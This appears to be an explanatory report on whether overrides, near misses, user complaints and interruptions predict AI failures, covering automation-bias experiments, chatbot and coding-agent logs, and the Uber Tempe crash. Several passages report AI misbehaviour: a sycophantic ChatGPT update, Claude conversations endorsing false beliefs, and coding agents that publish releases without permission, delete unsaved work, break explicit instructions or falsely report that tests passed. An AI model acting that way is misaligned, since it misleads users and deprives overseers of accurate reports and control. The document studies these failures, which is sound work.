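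Case type matters because a model can fail for one group of patients while its average performance barely changes. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* compared cardiologists' readings of heart scans with an AI system's. Disagreements were concentrated among patients with several risk factors or established heart disease. The AI may be weak on complicated patients, or these patients may be hard for anyone to diagnose. Many cardiologists in the study's survey said they would order more tests after a disagreement, and a log that records only "accept" or "override" would miss that response.

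The later outcome is the most informative thing to add to a log and the hardest to collect. Even finding out whether the doctor really accepted the advice takes follow-up. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many doctors changed an order after an alert and then placed the original order again. It counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, where a simple log would have recorded an acceptance.

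A hospital also needs outcomes for accepted advice, which it could get from random checks like the one in the triage example. Reviewers could judge accepted and rejected advice together, without knowing which was which. If they found errors equally often in both groups, the hospital would know that its override rate did not measure the quality of the software.

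## Experiments on how people respond to near misses and automation errors

In a hospital, the software, the patients and the staff can all change in the same month, so it is hard to tell why the override rate rose or fell. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding in advance which recommendations will be wrong and counting how many people notice. They can also test whether people who learn of a near miss treat it as a warning.

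### Near misses that reassure

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations learn little from near misses because managers count them as successes and then feel safer. They distinguished between statistical risk, which comes from data, and perceived risk, which is how dangerous a situation feels. In one experiment, they showed all participants data on past failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People who learned of a near miss often judged the decision behind it to be good, then took more risk themselves.

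A little reassurance after a near miss is reasonable. Suppose a manager thinks a certain triage error is equally likely to kill 1 patient in 10 or 1 in 100. Her best estimate of the risk per error is 5.5 percent. After three such errors that harm nobody, her estimate falls to 4.9 percent by Bayes' theorem. But if she had expected only one error, seeing three should probably raise her estimate of how often it happens by more than enough to offset that drop. In the precursor model, she would then expect more deaths than before.

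Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People who saw it as a disaster that didn't occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier choices, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect and encouraged precautions. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* explains that researchers call these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, although the difference is often in how people see the event. A report on the heart attack patient could say that the nurse spotted the error and the patient got treatment in time, or that the patient would probably have died if the nurse hadn't happened to look up. Both are true, but the second is more likely to make a manager act.

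Dillon-Merrill (2020), in *How near misses*, draws a similar lesson for public warnings. People respond differently to the same statistics depending on the near misses they have experienced, so statistics alone may not make them act. An incident form could address this by including a question about what would have happened without the rescue.

Near misses also reassure some people more easily than others. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. Two managers could therefore read the same report and draw opposite conclusions. The near-miss researchers writing on PreventionWeb left open which interpretation a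 group, such as a safety committee, adopts when its members disagree.

Expertise may do little to keep people cautious after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports studies in which both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions after a near miss with a flood or hurricane. According to AIHA's article, however, safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings before an accident.

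If staff see a near miss as proof that the safeguards work, they may not bother to report it, which would make near-miss counts a less reliable leading indicator. A long run of lucky escapes could then lower the count while making people less careful.

### Complacency after twenty minutes

In a classic aviation experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

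For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied. But when participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

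Because the effect sets in quickly, override monitoring that starts late can miss it. For example, a hospital that starts recording overrides a month after installing new software may take its baseline from nurses who have already become less vigilant, and the rate would then look reassuringly stable.

The effect of other tasks suggests that workload can also change the override rate. Suppose the triage software is wrong 10 percent of the time and nurses reject 5 percent of its correct recommendations. If they catch 80 percent of its errors on quiet shifts and 40 percent on busy ones, the override rate is 12.5 percent on quiet shifts and 8.5 percent on busy ones. If a hospital gets busier over the year, its override rate will fall even if the software doesn't change, so it should compare shifts with similar workloads.

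The constant group included people whose automation was constantly poor. This suggests that steady performance can breed complacency even when it isn't very good.

### Following wrong AI advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, ran the best-known medical experiment of this kind, published in 2023. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions over other evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

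| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI product in the previous experiment was fictitious, so that experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from AI. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then read them again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose images that included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy breasts where it had marked something suspicious.

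On the missed cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. They also looked around these images slightly less with AI, making 0.44 eye fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it. But when the AI raised false alarms on healthy cases, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, perhaps because the AI showed a suspicion score with each mark and a low score reassured them.

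An override log would record the false alarms that readers dismissed but, as with missing hospital alerts, would not record the cancers they overlooked because the AI had not flagged them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want vendors to prioritize reducing missed cancers, since human readers may dismiss false alarms.

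An AI's wrong answer can mislead radiologists even when they form their own opinion first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues manipulated the AI's output to make it wrong. Radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before reading the image. When they read the image first, they still switched from a correct reading to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180.

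Heatmaps helped more, cutting the rate among junior radiologists from 41.7 to 20.0 percent. AuntMinnieEurope reports an overall rate with heatmaps of about one case in five. If software is wrong 10 percent of the time and people follow 20 percent of its errors instead of 36 percent, the override rate rises by about 1.6 percentage points. A hospital that added heatmaps could wrongly conclude from this rise that its software had got worse, when its staff were catching more errors.

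### What people learn without feedback

Radiologists often wait months to learn whether a reading was right, and many users of AI advice never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this delayed or missing feedback matters. Psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question the student had been unsure about, and the model always disagreed with the student.

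Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The table shows how many adopted the model's answer to the fifth question.

| Model's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 95% | 90% |
| Half correct | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students overrode the model 10 to 12 percent of the time, whether it had always been right or always been wrong. The override rate on this question was therefore almost useless for judging the model's record.

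Overrides were a better signal of wrong advice on the first four questions, which the researchers had picked from those where students felt very sure of their answers. Even without feedback, students who disagreed with the model rejected 47 percent of its wrong advice and 17 percent of its right advice. Overrides may therefore be most informative when people know the subject well. A hospital could test this by asking clinicians for their answer and how confident they are in it before showing them the AI's answer.

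Jones and colleagues ran a third experiment with 420 students, randomly choosing which students received feedback. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among students who received feedback, the model changed the minds of 67 percent if it had been right earlier and 21 percent if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

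Across the experiment, the model persuaded 42 percent of students when it conversed with them, but only 17 percent when it stated its answer in a single line. If a hospital replaced a risk score with a chatbot that argued for its assessment, staff might override it less often even if its advice were no better.

Users sometimes trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. In such a setting, a high override rate could mostly reflect people rejecting good recommendations.

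The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to fix wrong labels when fixing them took extra effort. Adding two clicks to each override could therefore lower the override rate and make the software look more accurate.

### Planting errors to measure vigilance

Many things can change the override rate, so a hospital needs to measure separately how well its staff catch errors. It can do this by planting errors and counting how many people find them.

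In two trials, researchers planted errors in the advice that ChatGPT gave to doctors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes the first, in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases. Those whose advice contained errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. In the second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three of the six cases contained planted errors. Some of the 72 physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The overall reasoning scores in these trials don't show how many errors the doctors noticed.

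In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) counted the errors directly. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. In two others, the code visibly failed the checks, and in the last two it was correct.

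Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking users whether the output was right would have been a poor substitute for the test. Time spent on the task was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants were no better at catching silent defects after a visible failure. If the pattern holds, a visible failure works like a near miss that makes people more careful for only one task.

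To separate better software from less watchful users, the hospital can combine a planted-error test with the earlier formula for the override rate. With r for the override rate, rearranging that formula gives the software's error rate, e, in terms of the detection rate, d, and the false override rate, f:

e = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the earlier example, the software was initially wrong 10 percent of the time, and the override rate later fell from 12.5 to 7.5 percent. Suppose the hospital now gives nurses 200 simulated cases with wrong recommendations, mixed with others whose recommendations are correct, and the nurses reject 5 percent of the correct ones. If they catch 160 of the 200 errors, the detection rate d is 80 percent and the software's error rate e is 3.3 percent, so the software has improved. If they catch only 60, d is 30 percent and e is still 10 percent, so the nurses have become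 less watchful.

The estimate of e is uncertain. With 60 of 200 errors caught, d could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 37 percent, which puts e between about 8 and 13 percent. The estimate is also sensitive to f. If nurses actually reject 4 percent of correct recommendations instead of 5, e rises from 10 to 13.5 percent. Measuring f to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 correct recommendations. However, the drop in detection from 80 to 30 percent is far too large to be chance and would alone justify retraining the nurses.

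Planted errors are especially useful when software is rarely wrong. If only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a doctor who reviews 500 accepted recommendations will probably find no errors, but 200 planted errors still measure vigilance as well as they would with less accurate software.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. In the coding experiment, people resolved between 8 and 75 percent of silent defects, depending on the task. A hospital that plants only obvious mistakes will overestimate how many real errors its staff catch. Staff who know about the test may also check more carefully during it, and revealing each planted error could make them more attentive for the next few cases. The hospital should use simulated patients or make sure it can withdraw a wrong recommendation before anyone acts on it.

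### Confusion about modes

Mode confusion is a kind of user confusion in which a person is wrong about which mode a system is in. A mode is a setting that changes how the system responds to the same input. For example, a car may keep its distance from the vehicle ahead in one mode and also steer in another. A driver who wrongly believes the car is steering may let go of the wheel. Pilots in flight simulators have made similar mistakes after failing to notice that the autopilot had changed mode by itself.

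To show that confusion came before a wrong action, an experimenter has to record what the person believes before they act. One way is to pause a simulator after a mode change, ask which mode is active, then let the person continue. If people who answer wrongly later make more errors than those who answer correctly, confusion would be a useful early warning. Answers collected after the error are much weaker evidence, because people may use what went wrong to work out what they should have believed.

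In their chatbot experiments, Jones and colleagues instructed the model to argue for assigned answers, which put it in something like a misleading mode when the answer was wrong. In the experiment with feedback, students whose model had been wrong on the first four questions noticed that it was often wrong but couldn't tell why. On a seven-point scale, they gave 5.7 to the explanation that it had made mistakes and 5.9 to the explanation that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. They gave these ratings after the last conversation, so the ratings can't show whether confusion led anyone to accept bad advice.

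Confusion should also be distinguished from complacency. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants at the start that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, but participants still missed most silent defects. Some may have forgotten the warning, but others probably knew the limits of the checks and didn't look further. A clearer explanation of the software would help the first group but do little for the second.

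### Trained staff over months

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias, because many participants have little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Several of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

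The mammography experiments are an exception, since they had radiologists read real images and still found large effects. But they contained far more AI errors than a clinic would expect. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong, and Taib and colleagues chose 60 images, 28 of which the AI got wrong. Rarer errors could make readers more complacent, because the AI would be right for weeks at a time, but readers who use the same product for a year may learn which cancers it tends to miss.

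Short tasks can't show which of these effects is stronger. The flight simulator sessions added up to two hours, and conversations in the first chatbot experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Hospital staff work with the same software for months, talk to colleagues about its mistakes and may be held responsible for their own. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who had done the job before the tool was introduced, often corrected its wrong scores without being told they were wrong.

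The experiments are good evidence that detection can fall sharply while users stay confident, but a hospital can't use their detection rates in its own calculations. It would have to measure its own rate by repeating a test with planted errors on the same staff every few months, and compare the results with the override rate over the same period.

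## Confusion, frustration and interruptions in chatbot and agent logs

A chatbot company can't easily plant errors to test millions of users, as a hospital can with its own staff, but it does have a record of what those users type. If people tend to get confused or annoyed before something goes badly wrong, the company could look for early warnings in those logs.

### Signs of confusion and frustration

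Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give his two-year-old daughter, and the chatbot replies with an adult dose. The table shows some ways he might react and why each is an imperfect sign of a bad answer.

| Sign in the log | What the father does | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased request | Asks again and adds his daughter's weight | He has thought of a better question |
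| Correction | Writes "she's two, not an adult" | He forgot to give her age the first time |
| Abandonment | Closes the window | He has what he needs |
| Low rating | Clicks the thumbs-down button | He wanted a shorter answer |
| Complaint | Writes to the company | He is angry about the price |

He might also believe the answer and thank the chatbot, which would be the most dangerous reaction but would look like a success in the log.

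These signs detect frustration better than confusion, because a confused user, like the nurse who thought the triage system read her notes, has no reason to complain. Confusion appears in a log only when the user reveals a false belief, for example by asking a chatbot with no email access whether it has sent his message yet.

### How well models detect these signs

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so researchers usually have a language model classify them. To test how well this works, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the users' messages in 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The labels covered praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

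The model found 35.9 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1 percent of the messages it flagged did contain some. For every 1,000 messages with feedback, it would find 359 and wrongly flag about 229 others. On short extracts that always ended in feedback, it found 69.2 percent.

A company that only wants to see a trend can tolerate many missed messages, as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same. If real feedback doubled and the false alarms didn't change, the number of flagged messages would rise from 588 to 947. This 61 percent increase would understate the doubling but still be easy to notice.

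Classifiers seem to do better on narrower kinds of conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, compared a model's labels with those of trained assistants on 500 chats. The model was more than 85 percent accurate on every measure. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was above 0.8.

One of the model's mistakes is worrying for early warning. A customer wrote, "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?", referring to a promotion. The model labelled the message neutral because of the polite greeting, while the assistants recognised mild frustration because people who ask about a failed promotion are usually annoyed. A classifier that misses mild frustration will tend to detect a problem only after users have become openly angry.

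Dissatisfaction may also be harder to detect than satisfaction. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to look for both in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4's agreement with human experts, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. About 12.8 percent of conversations with more than one exchange contained either signal.

Even a correctly labelled complaint can be a misleading sign of failure. *WildReward* (2026) found users giving negative feedback when a model had good reason to refuse a request, and corrected about 572 labels for this reason. Liu, Zhang and Choi found users praising a model for complying with a harmful request. A company that made its chatbot better at refusing such requests could therefore get more complaints and less praise. The effect on the overall figures would probably be small, because refusals made up less than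 3 percent of the responses in their samples, but it could be large for dangerous topics.

Abandonment is even harder to identify, because someone has to judge whether the user got what they came for. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers labeled 300 WildChat conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one researcher 52 percent of the time and with the other 39 percent. The researchers also disagreed with each other, mostly about conversations with no real task, such as those where the user just writes "Hi".

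The sample contained equal numbers of conversations with each of the model's three labels. Across all of WildChat, where unfinished conversations are relatively rare, the researchers estimate that agreement would be 72 and 81 percent. These figures offer little reassurance to a company searching for unfinished conversations, because the model was evidently less reliable on the rarer labels.

### Frustration in a single word

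Speech adds another difficulty, because many systems analyse only a transcript. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that phones eye patients for routine follow-up. About 59 percent of the patients' turns were only one or two words long. In two calls, patients gave the same answer to similar questions, "Some of the time", but listeners judged only one of them frustrated, a difference that a transcript of the words would not show.

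In 30 calls, listeners identified 39 one-word answers as sounding frustrated. Five AI models each flagged only three or four of them from the transcript. Given the recordings and told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23, but it flagged only four with a more general instruction. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse overall with recordings than with transcripts, so a company can't assume that adding audio or upgrading the model is enough to catch this frustration.

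The comparison slightly favors the listeners, because they could hear the surrounding conversation while the models got one turn at a time. Michael and colleagues also picked calls that were likely to contain frustration, so their figures don't measure how common it is. The result still matters for tracking trends. If a company moved its users from typing to speech, their answers might get shorter, and the classifier could detect less frustration even if it had increased.

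Even a perfect classifier of user confusion and frustration would miss most failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that 79 percent of the AI's failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the old responses with ones from three recent models, there were far fewer failures, but the vast majority were still invisible.

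### Failures that people report and monitors miss

When users do complain, they can reveal failures that automated monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, and monitors detected the rest. In other cloud services, people reported only 13.7 percent.

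"People" here includes both Microsoft's engineers and its customers, so the figure doesn't measure user complaints. Chen and colleagues single out only "invalid inference", in which the service runs normally but returns a bad result, as a kind of incident often reported by users.

In a separate analysis of high-severity incidents, 14.5 percent were of this kind. Most of these involved poor or meaningless answers. In the rest, content filters let harmful text through or blocked harmless requests. The other high-severity incidents involved slow or unavailable services (49.8 percent) and failed deployments (35.7 percent).

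It makes sense that users would notice bad answers before automated monitors do. A monitor can easily detect that a server has stopped responding, but a server with a faulty graphics chip may return gibberish as quickly as a good answer, and users can recognize gibberish by reading it.

People's reports were also less likely than monitors' alerts to be false alarms (6.6 percent compared with 11.0 percent). But the incidents that people reported took longer to resolve, and 14.3 percent of them had to move from one team to another, compared with about 9 percent of those that monitors detected. A monitor's alert often identifies the faulty service and links to instructions for fixing it, whereas a customer may only know that the answers have got worse.

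Microsoft may rely less on people now. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The study also leaves out any failure that neither a person nor a monitor noticed. If the father in the earlier example believed the wrong dose, his case would be in neither the 38.3 percent nor the 61.7 percent. Sidhu and colleagues warn that some harms, especially those whose effects are spread widely, may be discovered only if the people affected report them.

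### Harm that pleases users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

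OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. User feedback was among the signals it was monitoring that weekend, so feedback may have helped reveal the problem, although it had not prevented it.

The testers' unease was the better warning in this case, but one case isn't enough to judge how reliable such unease is in general. Testers may feel that many updates are slightly off, including ones that turn out to be fine. To know how often they are right, OpenAI would need to record their impressions of every update and what happened afterwards.

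The ratings were also weak evidence because OpenAI had started to train the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably earn them, so they are no longer an independent check on whether it has improved. This resembles the hospital that rewards staff for low near-miss counts and gets fewer reports.

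A much larger study suggests that the problem isn't confined to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, about 1 in 1,300.

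Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three effects received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or made judgements that didn't reflect them. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". But the researchers identified these conversations partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings are hardly surprising. The contrast suggests that ratings fall once users recognise the harm. That is too late for an early warning, and people who have adopted a false belief may never realise it is false.

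This shows that a company waiting for ratings to fall could miss this kind of harm completely. It doesn't prove that users prefer harmful answers, because each rating applied to a whole conversation, only some users chose to give one, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

How users talk to the AI may be a better warning sign. Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who treated Claude as an authority, became emotionally attached to it, depended on it to function or were in a vulnerable state, such as a mental health crisis. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs of actual harm were more common when each of these factors was more severe. However, a model rated both the factors and the harm from the same conversation, so the result can't show that the factors appeared before the harm.

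### Approvals and interruptions in coding agents

An AI agent can act as well as talk. A coding agent, for example, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its logs record when the user stopped it, which is close to an override.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user had turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

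The higher interruption rate may just reflect a different way of supervising. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 of every 100 turns, and users notice 8 of these errors. A new user who checks every action might prevent 5 of those 8 by refusing permission and interrupt the agent for the other 3. An experienced user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt the agent for all 8. The interruption rate rises from 3 to 8 percent, even though the agent is no worse and the users notice just as many errors.

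Experienced users take a different risk, because they may interrupt the agent only after it has deleted a file. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions on its wider platform were irreversible, so users can probably undo most such mistakes.

Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Their turns may be longer too, which gives them more time to interrupt. People who disliked the agent or found it useless probably left before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience, so some of the rise could come from who stayed rather than from changes in users' behavior.

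Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them, and the most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To correct the agent or give it missing technical context | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing the code | 7% |
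| The user had changed the requirements | 5% |

A company looking for early warnings should track the first two separately from the rest, and a rise in the third might be a good sign.

Interruptions can also fall because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two changes together are more informative than the fall in interventions alone, although Claude also judged whether the tasks succeeded.

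Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, since complacency would tend to reduce interruptions. But these logs, like a hospital's override log, don't measure how many errors users missed. Asking users to approve every action doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors either, because frequent requests can cause approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports a test in which only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

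In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most plans. In this mode, software decides whether to block an action. A rise in automatic approval after that date may reflect the new default rather than greater trust, so Anthropic can't simply extend its earlier trend.

The agent's own questions are another possible signal, similar to a robotaxi's requests for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But in logs that open-source developers had agreed to share, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification less often than users interrupted it (about 3 percent of turns versus 4.5 percent). The two groups of users probably differ, and the researchers may have counted questions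 differently, so a rate from one dataset is a poor benchmark for another.

### Whether pushback predicts damage

None of these studies follows users to find out whether confusion, frustration or interruptions came before serious harm. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, as it looks at what happened when developers objected to something an agent had done.

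Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for these objections. The search found 29,896 cases, and a second check removed almost half, leaving 16,118. Experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

In 90.5 percent of the cases, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.44 percent involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 cases, or about 1 in 1,500, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In some of these, the agent published a release without permission or deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history.

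That ratio can't serve as a forecast, although it resembles the conditional probability of harm in the precursor model. A case enters the data when the developer objects, and a developer whose work has been deleted objects after the deletion, too late for the pushback to be a warning. The figure of 11 is also uncertain, because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64 of 100 sampled cases. The ratio also depends on developers stepping in. In 91 percent of the cases where the conversation showed how a problem was resolved, the agent fixed it only after pushback. With less attentive developers, more of the harmless cases might have ended in damage.

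One of the results could help predict later problems. If a session contained at least one of these problems, the next session on the same project had a 52 percent chance of containing one, compared with 34 percent otherwise. A company could use this to decide which projects need attention. But it predicts more pushback, not more damage, and a difficult project or a demanding developer could explain the pattern.

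A low rate of pushback can accompany more far-reaching damage. Developers who used an agent inside a code editor had 0.132 of these problems per message, compared with 0.051 for those who used one from the command line. But when command-line agents caused damage, it reached external systems, such as live services, in 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.6 percent for agents in editors. Command-line agents tend to have broader tasks and less supervision, so developers may object less often per message, but to more serious problems.

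The overall rate of problems per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents that broke explicit instructions or misreported their own work. An agent that wrongly reports that its tests passed directly confuses the user, because the developer believes the code works. Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that developers discovered.

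These rates depend heavily on the definition of pushback. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, roughly nine times the rate of problems that Tang and colleagues found in command-line sessions, even though some of those sessions came from an earlier release of the dataset that Baumann and colleagues used. Baumann and colleagues counted every correction, rejection or report of failure, while Tang and colleagues grouped related messages into a single problem and discarded weakly supported cases. A company that switched from the first definition to the second could mistake the resulting drop for an improvement in its agent.

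Baumann and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that pushback tracks hidden faults. Developers pushed back about as often whether the agent had written none, some or nearly all of the code in a session. But a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all of the code, compared with 0.15 when the work was shared and 0.12 when people had written everything. Perhaps developers didn't object to these flaws because they couldn't see them.

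These are two separate findings, and Baumann and colleagues did not test whether individual sessions with more pushback produced safer or more dangerous code. Researchers could check this with the dataset, which links each session to the code it produced. But a vulnerability is only a precursor to harm, so they would also need to know which ones attackers later exploited.

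## What came before serious AI failures

None of the studies of chatbot and agent logs could link warning signs to later serious harm, because so little serious harm occurred. Investigators of known failures start with the harm and work backward to find out who had noticed something wrong, what those people did, and whether the problem they noticed was related to the cause.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

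On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes failures in both the software and its supervision.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, discarding the record of her earlier positions each time. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second, partly so that the operator could take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. An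 attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see her and react.

Five days earlier, a manager named Robbie Miller had emailed the top executives of Uber's self-driving unit to warn that the software was dangerous and that the backup drivers lacked proper training, Efrati reports in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. MyJoyOnline quotes Miller as writing that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, that is about 35 times the rate of reported crashes among human drivers, though he may have counted scrapes that few people would report. Backup drivers were also taking over from the software every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive.

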